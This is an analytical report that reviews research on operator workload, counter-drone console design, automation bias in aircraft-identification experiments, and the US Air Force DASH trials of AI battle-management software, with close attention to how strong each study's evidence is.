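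People fill in the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, from memory after the task. Asking for ratings during the task relies less on memory, but it interrupts people, and the busiest moments are the easiest to miss. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes field trials in which an experimenter asked the person commanding the robots for ratings about every ten minutes. In one session, the only rating due during a workload peak was missed because of a distraction.

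Response time is easy to record and matters for the time budget, but a quick response can be wrong. A steady response time may also give little warning that an operator is near the limit, because people can often keep up their speed for a while by trying harder.

Bodily signals can be used to measure workload continuously, without asking the operator questions. The method in *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) estimates mental workload from heart rate, pupil size, blinking and background noise, visual workload mostly from eye movements, and speech workload from the voice. Software trained on earlier experiments turns such signals into a score. But stress and fatigue also affect the heart and breathing, so a frightened operator with little to do may appear busy.

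### Noticing that one drone has vanished

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the number of drones changes. Participants watched 7-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. Between 2 and 4 seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. Participants then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

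In one experiment, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number of drones stayed the same or changed by 2 from one clip to the next. In the other, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16. Based on the designs, each person watched about 100 clips in the experiment with smaller changes and about 75 in the other.

Hunt and colleagues had three hypotheses:

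- After a swarm shrinks, workload stays higher than it would have been without the larger swarm beforehand.
- A swarm of a given size is less demanding if people reach it gradually than if they reach it in one jump.
- A large jump in either direction cancels both effects and returns workload to its usual level for that swarm size.

The table compares each kind of change with clips of the same size that followed no change.

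| Change in number of drones | Reported workload | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up by 2 or 4 | Same or lower | No clear pattern |
| Down by 2 or 4 | Mostly the same or higher | No clear pattern |
| Up by 8 or 12 | Little or no difference | Lower |
| Down by 8 or 12 | Little or no difference | Higher |

Hunt and colleagues conclude that their results support all three hypotheses, although participants' comments gave little support to the idea of gradual increases. The evidence is fairly weak. The paper shows the differences in graphs with error bars but reports no significance tests. In an earlier preprint, they had predicted that larger jumps would shift workload further from its usual level, the opposite of what they found. In the published version, they predict the result they obtained, so the "reset" idea still needs a new test.

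A simpler explanation for the workload ratings is that people may tend to repeat their last rating unless the swarm looks clearly different. Their ratings would then be too low after a small increase in swarm size and too high after a small decrease. After a large change they would reconsider, and the pattern would disappear. This would produce all three workload results even if the previous swarm had no effect on how hard people were working.

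People who had just gone from 8 drones to 16 were less accurate than people who had already been watching 16, yet they did not report a consistently higher workload. If the same is true of trained operators, asking them about their workload could fail to reveal a drop in accuracy when a wave of drones arrives.

The participants in Hunt and colleagues' study were online volunteers. Software can easily detect that a drone has vanished, and the researchers accept that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. They suggest increasing the number of drones in small steps so that operators can adjust, but in air defence the attacker decides how many arrive at once. A console could show the tracks a few at a time, but the operator would then learn about some of the drones later.

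### One commander and about 100 robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker describe field trials from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on using swarms in cities. In November 2021, small drones and ground robots searched a mock town at the US Army's Fort Campbell for printed markers that stood for hostile fighters, bombs and other objects. One person commanded them using a virtual reality headset that displayed a model of the town. The commander could order a survey of a building and let the software choose which vehicles to send, and each vehicle planned its own route. In one session, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated.

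Adams and colleagues collected data in 12 sessions from two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system. Every 5 seconds, software estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. The estimate reached 60 in 8 of the 12 sessions, but only 377 of 12,181 estimates (about 3 per cent) were that high, equivalent to 31 minutes of overload in nearly 17 hours.

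An average over 17 hours is little reassurance for air defence, where the demands come all at once. The longest spell of overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, more than twice the length of the 100-second raid in the time-budget example. An overloaded commander of robots can often let them wait, but an air defence operator cannot make attacking drones wait.

The number of vehicles does not explain when overload occurred. The table gives the planned number of vehicles and the share of estimates in the overload range for five of the sessions.

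| Session | Commander | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | A | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 | A | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 11 November, 16:30 | B | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 16 November, 10:00 | B | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | A, sharing command with B | 140 | 50 | 0% |

Commander A was overloaded most with only 26 vehicles, and not at all when sharing command of the largest swarm. Adams and colleagues attribute much of the overload to creating new orders during the mission, especially when the commander had to pick individual vehicles. Launching a prepared plan took little work, even when it sent out dozens of vehicles.

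In the session on 16 November, for example, visitors were watching and the commander was supposed to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. After the launch, some vehicles blocked one another. The commander would normally have let them resolve this on their own, but began writing new orders within minutes. Over the 35 minutes of the visit, 16 per cent of the workload estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5 per cent afterwards. The longest spell of overload came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to issue orders by hand to 30 simulated vehicles.

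Two problems limit the use of these figures as a measure of how many robots a person can follow. First, the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a fixed average from an earlier model for visual workload. The estimate therefore could not reflect any extra strain on the commander's eyes from watching more robots. Second, stress seems to have inflated the scores. At the start of the visitors' session, the estimate of physical workload was 61, though the commander was hardly exerting themselves and rated it at 18.

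The trials show that one well-practised person can command a large, mostly self-managing swarm, and that making new plans is hard work. They are weaker evidence that the number of robots doesn't matter. In The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, Adams called the work "the first step toward getting additional data" and said it was not a final solution.

### Why judging hostile drones is different

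*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) deliberately varied the number of drones. Six pilots from the delivery company Wing supervised simulated delivery drones in two one-hour sessions, with an average of about 30 drones in the air in the first and 76 in the second. Estimated workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the sessions.

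Six people are too few to support the researchers' claim that this debunks the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance. The larger number of drones also always came second, so practice may have made up for some of the extra work. A few pilots failed to pause deliveries when the weather report turned bad, and still had not done so when the researchers questioned them minutes later, probably because they had not noticed the change. Pilots whose workload was in the normal range could therefore still miss something important, and a delay of that length would outlast a 100-second raid.

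Before the sessions, the researchers had modelled the work of watching n drones as

workload = a × (1 + r × ln n)

where a is the workload of watching one drone and r, which they set at 0.5, controls how quickly workload grows. Under this formula, watching 20 drones is only 2.5 times as demanding as watching one, because a person can scan a group at a glance. Even so, the full model, which also included other duties, predicted overload in both sessions, so it overestimated the pilots' workload.

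Approving engagements one at a time does not become more efficient in this way, so 20 drones take 20 times as long as one. The difference comes from how often each drone needs individual attention. If a delivery drone needs 8 seconds of attention every 10 minutes, one person who does nothing else and never pauses can look after 75, compared with 10 attacking drones in the time-budget example.

A friendly drone transmits its position, battery level and current task. The commander knows whose it is and can usually give one order to a whole group. A hostile drone reveals as little as possible, and the operator may have to work out whether it is hostile. In the OFFSET trials, the robots' cameras read printed codes that identified each object. Adams and colleagues expect that workload could rise if recognition were less certain, or if the display included the software's confidence or live video,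 but they did not test this.

One incident in the trials resembled the air defence problem. Real and simulated drones appeared together on the display, and the software would assign either kind to a task. Commander A had to pick out only the simulated ones, because launching a real drone by mistake could have injured the safety crew. The commander recalled being "red lined" during this kind of work. The hard part was checking each drone's identity when a mistake could hurt somebody, which an air defence operator has to do throughout a raid.

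### The counter-drone console

The equipment can add to the operator's workload. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026), a paper from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, describes how operators may have to watch a map, a radar display, camera video, radio analysis and a stream of alerts while talking to other people. Bad weather and clutter cause false alarms, and a track that keeps dropping out can set off the same alert repeatedly. The sensors may also contradict one another, for instance when a drone without a radio link appears on the radar but not on the radio receiver. In urgent cases, the operator may have only a few tens of seconds to sort this out.

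Their recommendations come from trials of several manufacturers' equipment, as well as from simulations and operational systems.

| Problem | Recommended design |
|---|---|
| Old or doubtful tracks look as reliable as good ones | Fade tracks as they age and show uncertainty on the main map |
| The operator has to steer the camera by hand | Selecting a track points the camera at it |
| The evidence is spread over several windows | Put the latest image, radio identification and track history in one panel |
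| One object sets off many alerts | Group repeated alerts, and rank alerts by severity and confidence |
| A surge of tracks fills the map | Combine low-priority tracks and keep the labels of the main threats steady |

An operator who is not shown how old the data is may point a camera at a place the drone has already left, see empty sky and wrongly conclude that the alarm was false.

If automatic camera pointing cut each approval from 8 seconds to 6, the operator in the time-budget example could approve 13 engagements instead of 10. Doroftei and colleagues also recommend a replay of the last 15 to 30 seconds, which would help an operator who had looked away. But watching 16 seconds of replay at normal speed would take as long as two 8-second approvals, so the replay would be more useful in a quiet period than during a raid.

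The recommendation to combine low-priority tracks is riskier. It reduces clutter by making some objects less visible, so it depends on the software ranking them correctly. If the software gives an attacking drone a low priority, the operator may see it only as part of a group. Limiting repeated alerts carries a similar risk, because the operator may not get an alert for a second drone if the software treats it as a repeat of the first.

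These designs are plausible, but the paper does not show how well they work. It says one-action camera control and combined evidence had "clear, measurable impact" but gives no measurements and no controlled comparison between consoles with and without them. The recommendations are best read as the judgement of people who have watched many such systems in use.

Doroftei and colleagues also propose ways to measure the console and its operator together:

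- the time from an alert to the operator's acknowledgement
- the time from selecting a track to having a camera on it
- the time from an alert to a verified decision that the object is harmless or a threat
- the false-alarm rate
- the number of tracks the console can handle before it becomes slow to respond

They write that these measures distinguished well between systems in trials, but again publish no results. The measures would be more useful than sensor range alone for predicting how many drones an operator can handle. The time to a verified decision corresponds closely to the 8 seconds in the time-budget example, but also includes any time the alert waits for the operator.

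However, none of the five measures counts missed threats. A console that suppressed half of its alerts would probably produce fewer false alarms and faster responses, so it would score well even if some of the suppressed alerts were real attacks. A fair test would also have to record how many threats the operator never saw or wrongly dismissed.

More information on the screen can also make the work harder. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants watched simulated drone missions in which the software explained its actions. Median workload scores were 66 and 72.5 in two simpler scenarios, and 86 and 84.5 in two where several events happened at once. The median was 74 in another scenario with simultaneous events, where participants did not need to look away from the map to a video. The scenarios differed in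 other ways, but the results fit the advice to keep evidence in one place. They also suggest that explanations should be short, because operators have to read them when they have the least time.

### The case for a single display

In Small Wars Journal's *C-UAS Operations* (2026), Bill Edwards, who directs counter-drone operations and training at the American company ENSCO, describes an operator switching between windows and monitors, each with data from a different sensor. With six or more feeds, he writes, she was struggling with the interface instead of fighting the drone. The operator has to match times, positions and track numbers in her head, which fusion software is meant to do.

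Edwards wants a "single pane of glass", one display that combines detection, identification, tracking, the available countermeasures and the legal limits on using them. He argues that this would speed up decisions, simplify training and make it easier to protect several sites at once. He thinks a better detector has limited value if its results appear on yet another screen. He writes mainly about American police forces and local authorities, and says his conclusions come from observation and general principles rather than a study.

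Security is one objection to his proposal. Some organisations keep sensors on separate networks so that an intruder who breaks into one cannot reach the others. Edwards accepts that the danger is real but thinks that physical isolation goes too far. Sensors could send data one way to a shared display, with strict limits on who can access what. This would make it harder for an intruder to move between sensors, but a compromised sensor could still send false tracks to the display. An operator who could still open each sensor's own data would be more likely to notice that only one sensor had reported a false track.

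Edwards also wants AI to choose what the display shows, bringing forward the few tracks that need immediate attention and suppressing the rest. That would probably reduce workload more than merging the windows, because the operator would have fewer tracks to judge. But the operator could then correct the software's mistakes only among the tracks on the display.

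## Whether people catch a wrong recommendation: aircraft identification experiments

Having a person approve each engagement protects against the software's mistakes only if that person notices them. The Patriot crews of 2003 did not, but a few accidents can't show how often people miss such mistakes. In an experiment, researchers can give many people deliberately wrong advice and count how many follow it, which is one way to measure automation bias. They can also measure the opposite error, algorithm aversion, by counting how many people reject correct advice.

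### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, Russia and China. Participants identified pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten test pictures, five easier and five harder, with some features partly or wholly hidden.

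After most answers, participants read the opinion of a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. The adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task in the high-confidence version and was still being tested and trained in the low-confidence version. In about one round in nine, participants got no advice and their first answer stood.

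The advisers were fictitious, and the researchers chose at random whether the advice would be right. The advice was therefore right about half the time, however well tested the adviser was supposed to be. There were only two possible answers, so it was no more accurate than random guessing.

### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after getting advice. Telling them that the adviser was well tested raised that rate by less than 2 percentage points, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. A harder picture raised it by about 4 points.

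Horowitz and Kahn combined each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

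People could switch towards the right answer or away from it, so this curve shows how much they relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. A more useful result is that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose with their AI background, from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. That suggests people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to follow it, although they may have differed from the others in many other ways.

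The practice scores are a reason for caution about all these figures. Participants averaged 53 per cent correct, and guessing would give 50. Many could barely identify the aircraft themselves, so following an adviser with "extensive testing" was sensible. An air defence operator who could not identify aircraft unaided would have the same difficulty checking the software.

### The repeat at West Point

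In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture showed enough for participants to check the answer themselves.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
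|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted, with 95% interval) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1) |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. After adjusting for AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex, Kahn and colleagues estimate the gap at 10.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 18. The cadets switched to a wrong recommendation only 20 times in total, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction is fairly secure.

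The rates of rejecting right advice were almost identical, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' training did not reduce algorithm aversion. But these figures probably count agreement as rejection. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it, and their totals of 1,592 and 516 rounds nearly equal the number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", saw that the AI agreed, and kept the answer would then count as having rejected right advice.

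A rough correction can separate real refusals from rounds in which people already agreed with the advice. If half the advice was right, the cadets' 44.4 per cent is equivalent to about 89 "rejections" in every 100 rounds with right advice. If their first answers were as accurate as during practice, the cadets already agreed with the advice in 77 of those 89 rounds. The other 12 were real refusals, out of the 23 rounds in which the cadet's first answer was wrong. The same calculation for the public gives 38 refusals out of 48. On these assumptions, cadets refused about half of the corrections they were offered and the public about four-fifths, so the groups may differ in algorithm aversion after all. The estimate depends heavily on how accurate first answers were under time pressure, which Kahn and colleagues do not report.

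The correction also widens the gap in automation bias between the cadets and the public. Only a person who starts with the right answer can switch to a wrong one, and the cadets probably started with the right answer more often. Of the rounds that began with a right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong one in about 8 out of 77, and the public in about 18 out of 52.

### Are cadets better calibrated?

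Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are "better calibrated", meaning that their reliance on AI is closer to what its accuracy justifies. The rough estimate above supports this, since the cadets accepted 11 of 23 good corrections and only 8 of 77 bad ones. A low rate of automation bias would not be enough evidence alone, because someone who ignored all advice would score zero but would also reject every good correction.

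The cadets' response to the confidence labels is weaker support. They switched in 8.5 per cent of high-confidence rounds and 4.6 per cent of low-confidence ones, while the matched public switched at nearly the same rate in both (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of justified confidence. The cadets reacted reasonably to what they had read, but the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the one described as untested. The experiment therefore shows that cadets pay attention to a description of an adviser's quality, but not whether they would discover that the description was false.

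It is also unclear whether military training caused the difference. The members of the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. More of the cadets were men, more were studying science or engineering, and they were much better at the task. The adjusted model accounts for some of these differences but not the year or the country. In that model, AI background did not predict automation bias, which counts against the idea that knowing more about AI protected the cadets.

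The cadets were 236 volunteers from the 529 whom the course director invited, and they received a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points. The survey took a median of 12 minutes. Nobody was under attack, and no second aircraft arrived while the cadets were thinking about the first. Mistakes had no consequences, which could have made the cadets careless, and *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests the same about its own face-matching experiments. In a real raid, an operator would have more reason to check the advice but less time to do so.

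Kahn and colleagues also asked about attitudes and found that the cadets were warier than the public of claims that AI is more accurate than people. But people's stated trust is a poor predictor of what they do. In a simulator study of 17 active-duty military aviators at USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, stated trust was not enough to predict how they used automation. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a correlation of 0.45 between people's trust in an aid and how often they followed it, which leaves about 80 per cent of the variation unexplained.

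### Tasks in which most people followed wrong advice

Other experiments have found much higher rates. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

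The robot's opinions were random, although participants did not know that. In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers had been right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. People who changed their answer had been less sure of it than those who kept theirs. Participants were also less willing to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", so they seem to have taken the task seriously.

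In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) used a task closer to watching a radar screen. Online participants steered their own ship among six others and had to work out which one was hunting or shadowing them. After five moves, an aid highlighted the most likely suspect. The aid was right 87 per cent of the time. Participants were right about half the time without it and 75 per cent of the time with it. When the aid was wrong, participants still chose the ship it had highlighted in 71 per cent of trials, though some might have picked the same ship without it.

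In that task, the person and the aid together did 12 points worse than the aid alone, because people lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by catching mistakes. If an air defence system required an operator to approve such an aid's recommendations, decisions would be less accurate as well as slower, unless the operator's interventions prevented the mistakes that mattered most.

The studies' results may differ because the advice was easier to check in some than in others. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features and, in the easier rounds, a picture that showed enough of them. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only their memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second, and Patton and colleagues' participants had to remember how six ships had moved. The participants and the advisers also differed between studies, so this is only a plausible explanation.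 If it is right, a console that keeps the camera image and track history in view would help operators catch mistakes.

### Why a more accurate aid can hide its mistakes

This problem can persist even when the software rarely makes mistakes. Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, asked 73 people to monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34 per cent of participants caught the miss, and 67 per cent caught the false alarm. Trust fell among people who noticed the mistakes and rose among those who did not.

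An operator who overlooks an error therefore trusts the aid more and is likely to check it less. Errors are also harder to see when they are rare. Human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of targets that seldom appear, and *Flow-by-Flow (2026)* applies this finding to AI. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people in an earlier experiment detected more failures when an aid was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the job by hand.

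The number of mistakes that get through is the number the aid makes multiplied by the share the operator misses. Suppose an aid makes 10 mistakes in 100 identifications and the operator catches 8, so 2 get through. A better aid makes 5, but the operator has come to expect it to be right and catches only 2, so 3 get through. Halving the aid's mistakes makes the outcome worse only if the share the operator misses more than doubles. A large enough improvement in the aid will always reduce the total, but most of the protection then comes from the aid rather than the operator.

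Even an alert operator has good reason to defer to an accurate aid. Suppose friendly and hostile aircraft are equally common, the operator alone is right 90 per cent of the time, and the operator and the aid err independently. If the aid is right 70 per cent of the time, they disagree on 340 of every 1,000 tracks, and the operator is right in about 270 of those cases. If the aid is right 99 per cent of the time, they disagree on 108, and the operator is right in only about 9.

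An operator who wanted to be right as often as possible would follow the second aid every time and catch none of its mistakes. This would not be automation bias, because the aid is accurate enough to justify it. Overruling the aid makes sense if the operator has better evidence about a particular track, such as a call from a neighbouring unit, or if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Under the firing rule given earlier, an operator who thinks a track is friendly when the 99 per cent aid marks it hostile should hold fire only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than 11 times as bad as letting a hostile one through.

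### Aids that miss and aids that cry wolf

Two aids with the same accuracy can have very different effects on their users. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026, *Human Factors*), 68 people monitored simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a set of slides by co-author Yamani (2025), lists four versions of the aid. One was always right. The other three were right 70 per cent of the time, and of these, one was prone to misses and another to false alarms.

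The experiment separated two kinds of dependence. Compliance means acting when the aid gives a warning, and reliance means taking no action when it gives none. In Yamani's example of a smoke alarm, people comply by leaving when it sounds and rely on it by staying when it is silent.

False alarms and misses reduced trust by about the same amount, and trust grew during the experiment only with the perfect aid. But people complied less with the aid that gave false alarms and relied less on the aid that missed things. Earlier studies had found a similar pattern, but it may have arisen because one kind of error was easier to notice. Jackson and colleagues made the two equally noticeable and still found the pattern.

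Much of this behaviour is sensible. For example, an aid might make 6 mistakes when classifying 20 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. If all 6 are misses, it marks 4 tracks as hostile, all correctly, but 6 of the 16 unmarked tracks are also hostile. If all 6 are false alarms, it marks 16 tracks as hostile, only 10 of them correctly, but the 4 unmarked tracks are all harmless. An operator should act on the first aid's warnings but not assume that its unmarked tracks are harmless, and do the reverse with the second aid.

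In air defence, the software's alarm threshold therefore also affects how operators behave. A low threshold produces false alarms, which may make operators hesitate over a real attacker, while a high threshold produces misses, which may lead them to spend time searching through unmarked tracks. Requiring operators to approve each engagement guards only against false alarms, because a miss produces no proposal for them to review. The aircraft identification experiments did not test misses of this kind, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

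Yamani acknowledges in the slides that error rates of about 30 per cent were unrealistically high. With an aid that seldom fails, operators might see too few errors to learn which kind it tends to make. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) had participants monitor two drones at once and found that an unreliable drone made them trust and use a perfectly reliable one less. If one of a battery's sensors often raises false alarms, operators might discount the others too.

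### Showing confidence and reasons

Telling operators how far to trust the aid has had mixed results as a remedy. The cadets responded to such information, but the nine-country sample responded only slightly. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people using a mine-recognition aid trusted it more when they knew its false-alarm rate, but they trusted it equally whether that rate was high or low.

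A confidence score may be more useful for choosing which cases a person should examine. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks (2026)* describes sending people the 122 test questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, so the score did identify cases that needed help. But showing people the AI's two most likely answers improved their accuracy only on the questions the AI had got right, with no meaningful gain on those it had got wrong.

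Explanations do not always help people catch wrong recommendations. Half of Patton and colleagues' participants were told why the aid suspected a ship, for instance that it had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves. They trusted the aid more than the other participants did, and followed its wrong advice in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 68 per cent without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *AI Watchdog (2026)*, a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. An explanation such as "hostile because of its shape", shown next to a clear picture of the drone, might be that easy to check, but a list of twelve weighted factors would not be.

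In another USAARL experiment, displays that revealed more about the automation also increased workload and made people worse at monitoring the system.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If operators commit to an answer before they see the aid's, the advice cannot shape their first impression. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had people judge defendants in criminal cases and gave them AI support either before or after they made their own judgement. Wrong support harmed their judgements more when it came first. *AI Watchdog* concludes from earlier research that, in one-off decisions, techniques like this, which make people stop and think, reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do.

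These techniques do not always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three such techniques failed to reduce bias. Holbrook and colleagues' participants all answered before hearing the robot, yet most changed their answers when it disagreed.

The cadets also gave their own answers before seeing the advice, which may partly explain their low rate of automation bias. The rate might be higher at a console that displays "hostile" beside a track as soon as the track appears. A fair test would give half of the cadets the advice first, which neither aircraft identification experiment did.

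In air defence, the main drawback of having operators commit to an answer first is the time it takes. If this step lengthened each approval from 8 seconds to 12, the operator in the time-budget example could approve 6 engagements instead of 10. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans (2026)* also warns that too much interruption adds to mental load and can reduce performance. A commander could limit both problems by requiring the step only for tracks that might have a pilot on board.

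### Training with failures

Warning people that an aid makes mistakes seems to do little while they are using it. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images with an AI that was consistently wrong about one type. Participants who had been warned got 32 per cent of those images wrong, compared with 35 per cent for those who had not been warned and 4 per cent for those who had no AI. The warning had a larger effect after the AI was removed, when the error rate was 15 per cent for warned participants and 24 per cent for unwarned ones.

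Experiencing failures may work better than hearing about them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an automated alarm that also diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the alarm miss faults, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen the misses later checked the alarm more and overlooked fewer faults when it stayed silent. But they were just as likely as the others to accept a wrong diagnosis.

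*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, was more pessimistic. It concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The West Point result is some evidence against such a strong claim, though people were not randomly assigned to be cadets. Some evidence also suggests that experience helps people judge automation. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports on US Air Force research in which experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones.

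Bahner and colleagues' result suggests that training has to include the kind of error it is meant to prevent. Operators who had practised with drones the software missed would be more likely to search the unmarked tracks, but might still approve firing on a friendly jet that the software had labelled hostile. The practice on hard cases that Hawley wants for Patriot crews would therefore need to include both kinds of error.

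## The US Air Force's DASH experiments: speed against validity

In the aircraft identification experiments, people had to check one word of advice, "friendly" or "enemy". Air defence software may propose a whole plan, which takes longer to check and can go wrong in more ways. The US Air Force has been testing planning software since April 2025 in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The reports on DASH include figures for speed and some for errors, unlike the accounts of the SESU simulations behind the "human speed" claim.

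### Two weeks to write a program

Most participants are air battle managers, who follow the fighting on radar screens and direct aircraft and weapons. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), and each round in 2025 dealt with one.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) describes the procedure. The battle managers first work through a simulated scenario with their usual tools while software developers watch. The developers then have two weeks to write a program that helps with the decision, and they revise it as the battle managers try it in further simulations. Because the final comparison uses a similar scenario and the battle managers do the unaided run first, some of the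 improvement may come from practice.

The Air Force holds the rounds in an unclassified office in Las Vegas, so companies and allies can easily take part. Four companies and a military team wrote software for the first round, and six companies and a military team for each of the next two. Canadian battle managers joined the Americans in the first and third rounds, and British battle managers joined in the third.

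Most of the official figures appear in press releases by Deb Henley of Air Force public affairs. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that in the first round, the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. The second-round times come from Major General Robert Claude's remarks to reporters in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the third-round results.

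| Round in 2025 | Task | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Decide which actions are possible and permitted against an object | No times published | Crews' decision time fell sevenfold; software errors "on par" with people's |
| July | Choose the best weapon for an identified target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; accounts of their validity differ |
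| September | Plan an operation, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans valid | Under a minute; 97% valid for the best tool |

The sevenfold figure measures people working with the software, but the July and September times cover only the software, before anyone has read its output. Those times therefore cannot show how much sooner a crew would have decided.

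The software also depended on the accuracy of its input. In the first round, a commercial program transcribed the crews' spoken messages for other programs to use. It got 17.5 per cent of the words wrong, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fight's On!* (2025), and nobody used the transcripts. The laboratory trained a replacement partly on synthetic speech full of call signs, bearings and altitudes, which cut the error rate to 6 per cent. If errors were independent and equally likely for every word, the first program would transcribe a 12-word message correctly about 10 per cent of the time and the second 48 per cent. An operator checking a plan might not notice that it was based on a wrongly transcribed bearing.

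### Were the second round's plans as good as people's?

The July round's task, choosing a weapon for a target, is the closest of the three to air defence. Officials disagreed about the software's performance in that round. Henley writes in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". A few days after that release, Claude told reporters that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

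Claude gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that cloud would block the sensor's view of the target. The plan would look reasonable to anyone who didn't consider the weather. Breaking Defense points out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

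Both officials could be right. One company's software produced valid recommendations about 70 per cent of the time. If people had the same success rate, about one of their three plans would be invalid, compared with about three of the software's ten. The error rates would be equal, but a person choosing from the software's plans would have more invalid ones to find. The Air Force did not publish the human error rate for that round, so outsiders cannot tell what "on par" means in numbers.

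People and software may also make different mistakes, even if their overall error rates are the same. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts DASH, told DefenseScoop that some outputs were wrong because the Air Force had not given the software any weather data. A person would have considered the weather automatically. A battle manager used to checking colleagues' plans might not look for this mistake, because colleagues seldom make it.

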